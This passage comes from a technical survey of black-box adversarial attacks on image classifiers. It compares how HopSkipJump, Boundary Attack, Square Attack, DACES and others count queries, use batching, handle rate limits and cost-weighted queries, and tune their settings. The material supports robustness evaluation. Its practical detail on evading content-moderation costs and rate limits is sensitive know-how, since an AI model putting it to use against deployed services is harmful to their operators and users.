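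| Inference batch size | Calls for probes | All calls | Time at 2 ms | Time at 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,883 | 24,552 | 50 s | 41 min |
| 64 | 397 | 1,066 | 3.4 s | 108 s |
| 256 | 118 | 787 | 2.8 s | 80 s |
| 1,024 | 50 | 719 | 2.7 s | 73 s |

Almost all the gain comes from the first change, from 1 to 64. Beyond that, the 669 single queries dominate, and no inference batch size can reduce them. (Very large batches may also exceed the machine's memory.)

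An attacker who cared only about time could speed up the boundary search by using more queries. Twelve halvings, made one query at a time, narrow the stretch by a factor of 4,096. Querying 15 evenly spaced points in one call narrows it by a factor of 16, so three such calls achieve the same narrowing with 45 queries instead of 12. Over 50 iterations, this saves 450 calls but adds 1,650 queries.

The basic Boundary Attack cannot run its queries in large batches, because the starting position of each proposal depends on the answer to the previous one. A run of 25,000 proposals therefore takes 25,000 calls, or about 51 seconds at 2 milliseconds each. That is 15 times as long as HopSkipJump takes with nearly the same number of queries and an inference batch size of 64.

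Duwe and colleagues measured the effect on real attacks. They ran several label-only attacks for 30,000 queries per picture on the same type of graphics processor, an NVIDIA H100, and report the average running times:

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Queries per second on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 25.0 s | 23.6 s | 1,200 |
| CGBA | 75.2 s | 23.8 s | 399 |
| Triangle Attack | 126.0 s | 107.6 s | 238 |
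| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 300.5 s | 169.2 s | 100 |

DACES and (1+1)-CMA-ES are both evolutionary searches, which randomly vary the best changes found so far and keep the most successful variations. DACES mostly tries 23 variations per generation, while (1+1)-CMA-ES tries one, which Duwe and colleagues give as the reason for its long running time. All four attacks had the same query budget, so comparing them by queries alone would not have shown a twelvefold difference in time. DACES also took nearly as long on small CIFAR-100 images as on ImageNet images with 49 times as many values, which suggests that most of its running time comes from fixed overhead per generation rather than image size.

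While the search is still far from the boundary, DACES queries only one of its 23 variations, the one closest to the original picture. Once that variation gets the original label, DACES queries the best six, and when most of those six have crossed the boundary, it queries all 23. This lets it run 80% more generations on the same budget. By the model above, a generation with one query has nearly the same fixed delay as a generation with 23, so the saving in queries is larger than the saving in time.

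Duwe and colleagues left HopSkipJump out of the table because the implementation they used runs on a CPU, where it took 4,743 seconds per image. DACES took 4,332 seconds under the same conditions, about 170 times its average on the GPU. The omission reflects the software rather than the algorithm. HopSkipJump's large batches of queries suit a GPU well, and Chen and colleagues ran their own experiments on one.

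### What the clock measures

Dheekonda's two Counterfit logs show 3,251 queries a second in the newer run and 9,024 in the older one. Both runs used the same attack, digit classifier and inference batch size of 64. The logs do not record which machines were used, but the newer one lists its image files at a cloud storage address and the older one lists them in a local folder, so the runs probably took place on different computers. At the older run's rate, the newer run would have taken 2.7 seconds instead of 7.6. This difference does not reflect the quality of the attack or the robustness of the classifier.

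A limit on requests can reverse the order in which the two runs finish. The older run made more queries but finished first on a researcher's own computer. Google's image service used to allow 1,800 requests a minute, according to Chen and colleagues. At one picture per request, the older run's 32,125 queries would take at least 17.8 minutes under that limit, and the newer run's 24,552 would take at least 13.6.

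Sending requests in parallel saves time until the attack reaches the rate limit. If each answer takes 100 milliseconds, an attack that waits for every answer makes only ten queries a second, well below the limit of 30. At that rate, a Boundary Attack with 25,000 proposals would need about 42 minutes. HopSkipJump could send its probes in parallel at the full 30 a second, and would take about 14 minutes for a similar number of queries. If the service accepted 64 pictures in one request and counted them as one query, the 1,066 calls in the earlier example would take about 36 seconds under the same limit. A time estimate for a remote service therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to requests or to pictures.

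Elapsed time is useful when the attacks share a machine, a model and an inference batch size, as in the main comparison by Duwe and colleagues. Across papers, it is almost meaningless without those details. Query counts can be compared across computers as long as the attack settings stay the same.

### Queries wasted within a batch

Sending queries together can also increase their number, if the attack would have changed course after an early answer. This happens with attacks that stop at the first success. Suppose that an attack sends 64 candidates at once and the fifth succeeds. An attack that sent them singly would have stopped there, but this one has already made the other 59 queries. If the success is equally likely to fall anywhere in the batch, about 32 queries are wasted on average. For an attack that needs 2,000 queries, that adds less than 2%. For Square Attack's average of 112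 on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier of Javeri and colleagues, it would add 28%. (A report can give either the position of the first success or the number of queries sent, a choice that the next section takes up.)

In the Boundary Attack, the waste occurs throughout the search. An impatient version could send 25 proposals from the current position at once. As soon as one is accepted, the attack moves, and the proposals it made from the old position are out of date. How much this costs depends on how often the model accepts a proposal. If p is the share accepted and b is the number sent at once, the attack needs on average

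b / (1 − (1 − p)ᵇ)

queries to make one move, compared with 1/p when it sends them singly.

| Share accepted | Sent at once | Queries per move | Calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 4 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 in 50 | 25 | 63 | 2.5 |

When the model accepts one proposal in 50, batches of 25 cut the number of calls by a factor of 20 but use 26% more queries, which is worthwhile on a local machine. When it accepts one in four, batches of 25 use six times as many queries to save three calls per move.

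The acceptance rate changes during an attack, so no single batch size suits the whole run. The older version of the Boundary Attack in Foolbox starts with a batch size of 1 and by default adjusts it automatically between 1 and the maximum number of directions per iteration, which is 25. This makes the setting harder to report. If an automatic rule responds to how fast the computer runs, two computers can use different numbers of queries on the same search. To get a query count that others can reproduce, users can turn the adjustment off with tune_batch_size and fix the batch size at 1, but the attack will run more slowly.

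HopSkipJump uses every probe it sends, so none go out of date in this way. Its large batches cause a smaller problem when the query budget is tight. With init_eval 100 and a budget of 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 picture, five iterations use 907, not counting the search for a starting picture. At most 93 queries are left, and the sixth iteration needs 258. The researcher can leave the remainder unused, run the sixth iteration with fewer probes, or use 13 queries on a final boundary search. The boundary search is often the best choice for a test with a distance threshold.

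## Counting queries, stopping, and queries that cost more than others

Two researchers can run the same attack with the same settings and still report different query counts, because they count different things. They may also disagree about when the attack is over, or about whether every query should count equally.

### What goes into the count

The table lists every query in an untargeted HopSkipJump run on one CIFAR-10 picture, based on the HEART code. It assumes that the user supplies no label, that the first random picture works as a starting point and that every step succeeds on the first try. The last column uses the settings from the documentation's example, which makes only 10 probes per iteration.

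| Purpose of the queries | Default settings | 10 probes per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model's label for the clean picture | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting the clean picture again | 1 | 1 |
| Finding a random starting picture | 1 | 1 |
| Opening boundary search | 10 | 10 |
| Boundary searches in 50 iterations | 650 | 650 |
| Probes | 23,883 | 500 |
| Step tests | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 24,596 | 1,213 |

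Someone who counts only probes misses 3% of the queries at the default settings and 59% at the smaller ones.

The clean picture appears twice because the code predicts its label once before the attack and again when the attack starts. A paid service would charge for both queries. The extra query is trivial in a run of 24,596, but it matters more for score-based attacks that succeed within a few dozen.

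The search for a starting picture can matter much more. A targeted attack needs a picture with one particular label, and HEART tries up to 100 random ones by default. Five iterations on a CIFAR-10 picture use 907 queries, so the iterations alone fit a budget of 1,000. If the attack finds its starting picture only on the hundredth try, the clean prediction, the random pictures and the opening boundary search add 111 queries, and the full total of 1,018 exceeds the budget. If the user supplies a starting picture instead, the counter adds one query for checking it but leaves out any queries the user made while choosing it.

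If none of the 100 random pictures has the target label, the attack cannot begin, and the run ends after 101 queries. Including such failures in the average can make an attack seem to need fewer queries than it does. If 30 of 100 targeted runs end this way and the other 70 use about 24,640 queries each, the average over all runs is about 17,300, although no completed search took fewer than 24,000.

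HEART makes no separate final check because the last step test has already confirmed the label of the picture it returns. Researchers calculating the success rate usually send that picture to the model again, outside the attack's own count. This extra query hardly affects the total, but it can change the result if the classifier's outputs are random or if saving the picture has rounded its pixel values.

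### Counters in ART and HEART

The maintainer who suggested a query counter to amir1m also confirmed that ART had none for its black-box attacks and invited amir1m to contribute one. Another participant proposed calculating the total number of queries from the attack's parameters and using a counter to check that no operation was repeated.

This still seems to be the case. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lists no query counter for HopSkipJump, and the attack returns only the altered images. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, version 1.20.0 added a robustness score and support for newer object detection models, but no counter. The newest version listed in releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* is 1.20.1, a minor update. The code may contain an undocumented counter, but users could not rely on it remaining in later versions.

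A counter around the classifier counts every input passed through it, including clean predictions and any final check made with the same object. However, it keeps only one running total. If a single call attacks 100 pictures, dividing the total by 100 gives the mean, but the median and the individual counts are lost. The total also doesn't show when each attack first succeeded.

HEART keeps a separate total for each picture and records the position of every query that met the attack's goal. For an input in a batch,

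position = total after the batch − batch size + place in the batch

Suppose an attack has made 5,000 queries and then sends 223 probes, of which the seventeenth is the first to meet the goal. The recorded position is 5,223 − 223 + 17 = 5,017, though the attack has sent all 5,223 queries before it can read any of the answers to the probes.

The number of probes sent is the better figure for a query budget, since a service would charge for all 223. The position is useful for comparing searches without the effect of batching, but it depends partly on luck because the probes are random and could have gone out in any order.

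The log also contains the distance of each successful input from the original, which makes it possible to find the first success within a chosen bound. Several details of the code can lead to errors here:

- The distances are always ℓ2, even when the attack itself uses ℓ∞. The log therefore cannot show when a run first met an ℓ∞ bound.
- The distances use the classifier's own pixel scale. In the documentation's example, pixels run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ2 bound of 1.0 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes 255.
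- The list of distances includes failed random starting pictures, while the list of positions leaves them out. After 40 failed starts, the forty-first distance belongs to the first position. Matching the lists from the end avoids the problem.

### Stopping at the first success or running to the end

HEART's version of the ART attack runs for exactly max_iter iterations because its loop has no early exit. It continues even after the label has changed and the image has come within the researcher's distance threshold.

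The standard score-based loop in *Dashed Line Defense* stops at the first success or when the query budget runs out. An iteration may use several queries, so an attack that checks its budget only between iterations can exceed it. With 60 queries per iteration and a budget of 1,000, the seventeenth iteration starts after 960 queries and ends at 1,020. Under a strict count, a success found at the end of that iteration would be a failure.

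Suppose two attacks with the same budget and distance threshold succeed on the same five pictures. Attack A uses its whole budget, and attack B stops at the first success.

| Picture | A first succeeds | A stops | B first succeeds and stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1,000 | 140 |
| 2 | 130 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 3 | 210 | 1,000 | 350 |
| 4 | 260 | 1,000 | 510 |
| 5 | 410 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Average | 220 | 1,000 | 410 |

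If both papers report "average queries" without saying how they counted, A appears to need 1,000 and B 410. By first-success count, A needs only 220, about half as many as B. A's average of 1,000 is simply the budget the researcher chose. Raising that budget to 2,000 would double the average without changing the search at all. (Averages over first successes have their own problem, because the budget also decides which slow successes they include.)

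In real tests, an attack's total query count can be much larger than its count at first success. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet experiment, more than half the attacks had met a threshold of 3 by 5,000 queries, but the researchers let them continue to 25,000. The median total was therefore at least five times the median count at first success.

Without a distance threshold, a minimum-distance attack's first success is just its starting image. In the untargeted run in the first table, HEART would record that success at query 3.

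If the log records distances, a researcher can choose the threshold after the run. One full run gives the number of queries to first success for every ℓ2 threshold it reached, so two papers that used different thresholds can still be compared if they publish their logs. A run that stopped at its first success can't be used this way because it doesn't show how much smaller the change could have become.

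The log and the returned picture can disagree, however. For example, a boundary search may bring the picture to a distance of 2.9, inside a threshold of 3, but the last step of a 50-iteration run can increase that distance by up to 14%, to 3.3. The log then contains a success, although the returned picture is outside the threshold. HopSkipJump may also discard a probe that falls within the threshold, because it uses probes only to estimate a direction. Researchers can reasonably use the log to measure whether an attack ever found a suitable picture, but the resulting success rate is not comparable with one based on returned pictures.

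Users who want the attack to stop early can run it in short blocks, passing in the previous result with the `resume` flag and checking the distance after each block. HEART resets its counts to zero at every call, so users have to add up the counts themselves. After five blocks of 10 iterations at the default settings, the counter shows about 6,900 queries for the last block alone, while the total is about 24,600. Blocks of a single iteration reduce the overshoot to at most about 720 queries, but each block uses three extra queries to check the clean picture and the starting picture again.

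### When some queries cost more than others

All these counts treat queries as equally costly. In some settings the cost depends on the answer. A content-moderation system may review or penalise an upload that it recognises as explicit, for example, and take no action on one that it classifies as harmless. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, replace the query budget with a limit on

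total cost = c* · N_source + N_other

where N_source is the number of queries for which the model returns the original label, and N_other is the number for which it returns a different one. Each query in the first group costs c* times as much as one in the second. With c* = 1, the total cost is the ordinary query count. As c* grows, the cheap queries matter less and less, and in the limit only the expensive ones count.

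In a boundary search, fewer queries can cost more. Suppose the boundary is equally likely to lie in any of 1,024 short intervals between an original picture and one with a wrong label. Repeated halving finds it in 10 queries, the fewest possible on average. About half of them return the original label and cost c* each, while the rest cost 1 each, so the total is roughly 5c* + 5. A search that starts from the wrong-label end and checks every interval in turn makes about 512 queries that return a wrong label on average, then one that returns the original label, for a total of c* + 512. At c* = 10, halving costs 55 and the interval-by-interval search costs 522. At c* = 1,000, halving costs 5,005 and the other search costs 1,512, although it uses about 50 times as many queries. The two costs are equal when c* is about 127.

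Salmani and colleagues tested four label-only attacks on 500 ImageNet pictures that the classifiers labelled correctly. They ran each attack in its standard form and in a version adapted to c*, then compared the median ℓ2 distances at the same total cost. The table gives their results for HopSkipJump on one classifier. The third column is calculated from the formula, assuming that half the standard attack's queries are expensive, roughly the share they report for existing attacks.

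| c* | Total cost allowed | Queries the standard attack can afford | Median distance, standard | Median distance, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | about 6,700 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | about 3,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | about 500 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

The standard attack does not account for query cost. Its results get worse down the table because the allowance covers fewer queries, even though it rises from 10,000 to 250,000. The adapted version gains only 5% at c* = 2. At c* = 100 it cuts the median distance by more than half, because it uses a mix of queries with a lower average cost and can therefore make more of them. Query count alone would understate its efficiency.

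The relative cost can also change which standard attack does best. SurFree, a label-only attack that searches along random curved paths without estimating a gradient, had a much worse median than HopSkipJump at c* = 2 (4.09 against 2.24) but a better one at c* = 1,000 (17.49 against 23.72). This is probably because SurFree makes faster progress in its first few hundred queries, which are all that the allowance permits at the higher cost.

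The results for another classifier, ViT-B/32, are less convincing. With c* = 2, a total cost of 5,000 allows about 3,300 queries, and standard HopSkipJump had a median distance of 28.7. With c* = 100, a total cost of 150,000 allows about 3,000 queries, and the median was 4.21. The standard attack does not adapt to query costs, so the two medians should be close. Something else in the set-up must have differed, or one of the figures is wrong. The results in the table above do not have this problem, since the standard attack's distance rises steadily as the number of queries allowed falls.

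Ignoring cheap queries can be as misleading as treating all queries alike. Salmani and colleagues describe an earlier variant of HopSkipJump, designed to minimise only expensive queries, that makes about a million cheap queries for every hundred expensive ones. At c* = 1,000, those hundred expensive queries cost as much as 100,000 cheap ones, so the cheap queries account for 91% of the total cost. The expensive queries make up most of the cost only when c* is above 10,000.

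Salmani and colleagues choose the values of c* and do not measure them on a real service, so the results show how the attacks compare at a given price ratio, not which ratio is realistic. The formula also allows for only two prices. They suggest extending it to a different cost for each class, or to costs that depend on the model's confidence. (In tests of language models, cost also depends on the length of the text.)

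A paper that reports N_source and N_other separately doesn't have to choose a value of c*, because readers can apply their own. For an untargeted attack, both numbers can be worked out from HEART's log. N_other is the number of recorded positions, and N_source is the rest of the total, with a possible error of one if the user supplied the starting picture. If a run of 24,596 queries has 13,000 recorded positions, N_source is 11,596, and the weighted total is 70,980 at c* = 5 and about 1.17 million at c* = 100. This method doesn't work for targeted attacks, because the unrecorded queries then include some for which the model returned neither the original label nor the target.

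## Starting points and step sizes: sensitivity tests and automatic tuning

In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, init_size limits how many random-noise images HopSkipJump can test as starting points (100 by default). If none of them gets a suitable label, both the toolbox and Holistic AI's version return the original image unchanged. This counts as a failed attack, although the search for a small change never began.

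The probability of this failure is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the share of random pictures that get a suitable label and n is the number of independent draws. In an untargeted attack, q is often close to 1 and the first draw works, but a targeted attack needs one particular label. If a classifier assigned noise evenly to 10 labels, 100 draws would all fail in about one in 38,000 attacks. With 1,000 labels, they would all fail in 90%. Classifiers also tend to give most noise one of a few labels, so q may be practically zero for many targets. In that case, raising init_size only adds queries.

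Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by starting targeted attacks from a real picture of the target class, which the classifier will usually label correctly. They reverse the starting points when describing the algorithm, assigning blended noise to targeted attacks and a picture from the target class to untargeted ones, but state them correctly when describing the experiments.

### An attack at minimal settings

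HEART's tutorial *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks* runs the toolbox's HopSkipJump on ten aerial pictures, using a classifier with six labels. The untargeted example sets init_size and init_eval to 1, and for most of the pictures it prints "init adv example is not found, returning original image". In those cases, the single random picture tried as a starting point seems to have received the same label as the original.

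If the classifier assigned its six labels evenly to noise, such a match would normally happen for only one or two of the ten pictures. More likely, the classifier gives nearly all noise the same label, and most of the pictures have that label too. If so, 100 draws might also have failed, and the remedy would be to supply a real picture with a different label.

These failures limit how far the measured accuracy can fall. The classifier labels eight of the ten pictures correctly before any attack. HopSkipJump could change only the few pictures that had a valid start, so it could not have lowered the accuracy below 50%, however fragile the classifier. Another attack in the tutorial, which adds simulated laser beams to the pictures and allows ten random starts, lowers the accuracy to 50%. A reader judging by accuracy alone might think the laser attack is stronger, even though HopSkipJump was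 barely tested.

The remaining pictures got a very rough search. With init_eval at 1, the number of probes rises from one in the first iteration to ten in the hundredth, totalling 625. At this picture size, the boundary searches take about 1,600 queries and the step tests at least 100, so only about a quarter of the queries are used to estimate a direction. By the formula in the section on batch size, one probe in 150,528 dimensions gives a cosine of about 0.002. In the earlier flat example, a first step based on that estimate would increase the distance from 3.16 to about 4.4.

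Such settings are fine for this part of the tutorial, which is complete once one correctly classified picture gets a wrong label, but they would be useless for measuring robustness. HEART raises both settings to 100 for its targeted example.

### What a good start is worth

Chen and colleagues suggest that their targeted attack may get trapped in a bad local minimum because it starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class. At such a point, no small move helps, although a better solution exists elsewhere. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every attack the same target and starting picture.

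An attacker could also try several starting pictures and keep the one whose boundary point is closest to the original. On ImageNet this takes about 17 queries per candidate, one to check the label and 16 for a boundary search at the library's threshold. Ten candidates would use 17% of a budget of 1,000 queries but under 1% of a budget of 25,000. Starting from the closest boundary point does not guarantee the smallest final distance, so the extra queries may not improve the result.

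Score-based attacks can start from any picture within the perturbation bound, but the choice matters for them too. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested four starting patterns for Square Attack against ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The failure rate was 0.0% for every pattern.

| Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
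| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| Random values | 91 | 26 |

Starting from vertical stripes instead of random values cut the median query count by 58% but the average by only 20%. A good start helps most with easy images, while the hard ones, which account for most of the average, still need hundreds of changes. Against another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. The starting pattern mattered less under the ℓ2 bound, where the four patterns tested averaged between 616 and 696 queries.

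Attackers can also repeat a failed search from a new random starting point. Andriushchenko and colleagues used restarts against two classifiers of handwritten digits that had been hardened by training on adversarial examples. They allowed 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, a total budget of one million queries per picture, and counted a success if any run succeeded.

### Step size and probe distance in HopSkipJump

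HopSkipJump sets the first trial step in each iteration to the current distance divided by the square root of the iteration number t. Chen and colleagues compared this rule with six others on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Two used the current distance, either whole or divided by t. Three used a fixed length of 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. The last tried a range of lengths in every iteration and kept whichever led to the smallest distance. Under all seven rules, the attack halved any step that made the image lose its wrong label.

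The √t rule did best. The other two rules based on distance were slightly slower, and the fixed lengths hurt performance. A fixed length cannot suit the whole attack because the median distance on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.56 after 1,000 queries to 0.13 after 20,000, so a step of 0.1 that is short relative to the distance at first is nearly as long as the distance by the end. The √t rule also makes it unnecessary to try a range of lengths, which used more queries early on and eventually did about as well.

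Their test of the probe distance δ, described in the section on batch size, also favoured the recommended value, but the paper recommends two different values. The formula in the main text sets δ to the current distance divided by d, the number of values in the picture. The formula in the appendix, where the test appears, gives a δ ten times as large for the same boundary-search threshold. On CIFAR-10, the two formulas give 0.03% and 0.3% of the current distance.

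The test also included the value of δ from the main text, a tenth of the recommended one, which gave less accurate directions on average. This may be because, on a flat boundary, the smaller δ guarantees only that about 16 probes in 100 will cross back to the original label, while the recommended δ raises this to 46, close to the even split that gives the attack the most information. Someone who reimplements HopSkipJump from the main text alone may therefore get a weaker attack than the one in the test.

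### Attacks with one parameter

Square Attack has a parameter p, the share of the image that its first squares cover. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten values from 0.0125 to 0.4 against ResNet-50. On an image 224 pixels wide, these give squares 25 to 142 pixels wide. Under the ℓ∞ bound, the attack never failed and, at every value, averaged fewer than 140 queries, with a median below 20. The recommended value, 0.05, averaged 73 queries, so the worst value tested took less than twice as many.

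The test is good evidence of how p affects query counts on an easy target, but it cannot show how p affects the success rate, because every setting reached 100%. A harder target might well be more sensitive to p. In another test, the same researchers repeated the attack with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. The average number of queries was 72 with a standard deviation of 2 on ResNet-50, and 299 with a standard deviation of 47 on a hardened digit classifier. Changing only the seed therefore moved the average by about 3% on ResNet-50 and 16% on the digit classifier.

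Their own choices of p also varied much more between tasks than the sensitivity test might suggest. They used 0.05 for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, 0.01 for targeted ones and 0.8 for the hardened digit classifiers, an eightyfold range. (For the digit classifiers, the main text gives 0.8 and the appendix 0.3.)

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, compared the sensitivity of two attacks. Their own score-based attack divides the picture into blocks and raises or lowers all the values in a block by the full perturbation bound. It keeps the choices that help, then splits every block into four and continues. The other attack, Bandits, estimates gradients and uses information from each estimate in the next.

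The test used untargeted attacks on ImageNet. For their own attack, Moon and colleagues varied the initial block size between 32, 64 and 128 pixels. For Bandits, they varied three parameters, with three values each:

- exploration, which controls how widely the attack samples around its current estimate, at 0.1, 1 and 10
- probe distance, at 0.01, 0.1 and 1
- tile size, which controls how coarse the search is, at 25, 50 and 100.

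The block attack kept a high success rate at all three sizes. Bandits varied more in success rate and average query count. The plots show the same pattern at every query limit.

However, this comparison favours the block attack, which has only three settings, from three values of one parameter. Bandits has three values for each of three parameters, giving up to 27 settings, some with two or three extreme values at once. Its largest exploration value is also a hundred times the smallest, whereas the largest block size is only four times the smallest. Bandits could look more variable just because its settings varied more. Varying only its tile size, which also has a fourfold range, would have been a closer match.

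There is still good reason to expect the block attack to be stable, because it moves to smaller blocks if it does not succeed. With three colours, its grid contains 12 blocks at size 128, 48 at size 64 and 192 at size 32. If size 32 is needed, starting at 128 wastes only the queries for the first 60 blocks, plus any repeats. By contrast, a gradient-estimating attack with a bad step size keeps that step size until the budget runs out.

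### What "hyperparameter-free" leaves out

A hyperparameter is a setting that the user chooses before a run. Chen and colleagues describe HopSkipJump as "hyperparameter-free". The other two attacks have just one hyperparameter each, according to their papers, but all three attacks still contain numbers that somebody had to choose.

| Attack | Parameters, according to the paper | Other choices the researchers made |
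|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 100 probes in the first iteration, their growth with √t, the boundary-search threshold, the starting picture |
| Block attack | Initial block size | Groups of 64 blocks, one round of changes per block size, a noise grid of 256 × 256 |
| Square Attack | p | The starting pattern, and a schedule that halves p eight times |

The claim is true of HopSkipJump's step size and probe distance, which follow from formulas, but not of the attack as a whole. The published algorithm also takes the number of iterations and the initial number of probes as inputs, and these strongly affect the query count and the accuracy of each step, as earlier sections showed. Chen and colleagues themselves changed the boundary-search threshold when a randomised defence made the attack unstable.

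With a limit of 10,000 iterations, Square Attack halves p, which sets the size of its squares, at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. For any other limit, this schedule scales in proportion. With 1,000 iterations, the first halvings come at iterations 1, 5 and 20, so the attack uses smaller squares almost from the start. A run limited to 1,000 iterations therefore differs from the first 1,000 queries of a longer run, even if both start with the same p.

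### Settings chosen by grid search

Attacks with more parameters usually need tuning. In a grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each parameter, tries every combination and keeps the best. Moon and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 for two competing attacks, Bandits and NES (the gradient-estimating attack of Ilyas and colleagues). Each attack had four parameters. They tried three values for three of them and five for the fourth, for a total of 135 combinations per attack.

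The table gives the Bandits settings that Moon and colleagues used for untargeted attacks on a hardened CIFAR-10 network and an ordinary ImageNet network. For the ImageNet bound of 0.05, they used the Bandits creators' settings. They retuned the attack for the two smaller bounds.

| Setting | CIFAR-10, bound 0.03 | ImageNet, bound 0.01 | ImageNet, bound 0.03 | ImageNet, bound 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
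| Learning rate for the carried-over estimate | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Step size on the picture | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Exploration | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probe distance | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Tile size | 16 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The learning rate differs by a factor of 1,000 between the two networks at nearly the same bound. On ImageNet, the step size falls from 0.01 to 0.001 as the bound falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The smaller step makes sense because a single step of 0.01 would reach the smallest bound. Settings tuned for one perturbation bound may therefore work poorly for another, even on the same classifier.

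Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, found equally large differences between goals. Their score-based attacks look for a universal perturbation, a single change that causes errors when added to almost any picture. One version queries each picture once and the other twice, so that a defender cannot spot the attack by looking for near-identical inputs. Both build the change from a small tile repeated across the picture.

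They chose the settings by grid search, and the best ones varied with the classifier. For the one-query version on ImageNet, the best tile for untargeted attacks was 3 × 3 pixels, with 150 candidate tiles per round, each tested on one picture. The targeted attack needed a tile of 20 × 20 pixels and 500 candidates per round, each tested on 20 pictures, so one round took 10,000 queries instead of 150. Small tiles generally failed in targeted attacks, probably because they leave too little freedom to produce one particular label.

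Willmott and colleagues do not report how many queries the grid search used. A full untargeted run on ImageNet queries 40,000 pictures once each. Trying ten settings on the same classifier and pictures would query each picture ten times, which the attack is meant to avoid. The "once" in the title describes only the final run. The reported settings are also inconsistent. According to the text, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 used no tiling, but the list of settings includes a 4 × 4 tile for the one-query version.

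### Automatic tuning and the design of DACES

A tuning program can replace the fixed grid, using the results of earlier trials to select which settings to try next. Microsoft's Counterfit has an option to tune attacks with one such program, Optuna. Each trial still requires running the attack, so twenty HopSkipJump trials at 24,552 queries each, the count in the newer Counterfit log, would take about 490,000 queries for a single picture.

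DACES, the evolutionary label-only attack introduced in the section on batch size, was designed for automatic tuning. It has 18 parameters on ImageNet, far too many for a grid search, since three values of each would make 387 million combinations. Duwe and colleagues used a tuning program called SMAC3, which tests many settings with a small query limit and then only the promising ones with a larger limit. It minimised the area under the curve of distance against queries. This favours settings that do well throughout the attack, whereas the final distance alone reflects only the result at query 30,000.

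One of the tuned parameters controls the start of the search. DACES starts from the original picture, whereas HopSkipJump starts from one that is already misclassified. DACES samples small random changes around the original, and if none gives a wrong label, it widens the sampling and tries again. At the tuned setting, the width grows by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, per generation, which keeps the first adversarial example fairly close to the original.

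DACES wastes queries and may never reach the boundary if the width grows too slowly. Growing it too fast puts the first success far from the original, and the attack then has to move back toward it. Duwe and colleagues consider slow growth the greater risk. At the tuned value, DACES succeeded on every picture, though success here only meant finding some wrong label. Without this initial search, it failed on up to three of 200 pictures.

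The attack's selective querying, which classifies only part of each generation until the search is close to the boundary, also depends on the settings. In the version with 21 variations per generation, DACES queried one variation in 0.6% of generations, the best few in 61.6% and all of them in 37.8%. Querying only the best few provided nearly all the savings, about 23,800 queries per picture on average, compared with 323 from the first stage, which queried only one. For a few pictures, though, the first stage lasted more than 5,000 generations and saved far more than its average.

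Duwe and colleagues removed parts one at a time to see which mattered. Querying every variation hurt performance the most at nearly all budgets. Using the default parameters instead of the tuned ones hurt mainly in the first 10,000 queries, and the two versions performed similarly after that. This test used only one random seed, but it suggests that tuning mainly helps attackers with small budgets, who also have fewer queries available for it.

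### Why no setting is best for everything

An attack's success rate, query count and elapsed time can pull in different directions. Moon and colleagues tuned the momentum of NES, which controls how much of the previous direction carries over into the next step, for targeted attacks on ImageNet:

| Momentum | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 16,977 | 13,375 |
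| 0.7 | 99.7% | 16,284 | 12,650 |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 16,725 | 13,525 |

A momentum of 0.5 is worse than 0.7 on all three measures. The choice between 0.7 and 0.9 depends on whether success rate or query count matters more. Moon and colleagues chose 0.7 because it used the fewest queries on average, but for Bandits they chose the setting with the best success rate. The difference in success rate between 0.7 and 0.9 is tiny (one picture, if they tuned on the same 1,000 pictures as in the main test), but the same trade-off arises when the gaps are large.

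A tuning program minimises a single number, and a poor choice of number can lead it to a bad setting. Suppose setting A succeeds on 90% of pictures at an average of 500 queries, and setting B succeeds on 60% at an average of 200. A program that minimises the average over successes would choose B. If each failure counts as a full budget of 1,000 queries, B is still slightly better, with 520 queries per picture against 550 for A. If the budget is 10,000 and the extra queries bring no more successes, A is much better, with 1,450 against 4,120. The ranking under this measure therefore depends on the budget, even when the successes stay the same. Dividing the total number of queries, including those used in failed attacks, by the number of successes favours A at both budgets.

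The best setting can also change during an attack. Duwe and colleagues tuned two versions of DACES that both search on a coarse grid. One version enlarges the change smoothly, and the other enlarges it in visible blocks. The table gives median ℓ2 distances on an ordinary ResNet-50 and a hardened one.

| Queries | Ordinary, smooth | Ordinary, blocks | Hardened, smooth | Hardened, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
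| 1,000 | 13.19 | 16.06 | 28.32 | 22.72 |
| 10,000 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 4.17 | 3.09 |
| 30,000 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.92 | 1.73 |

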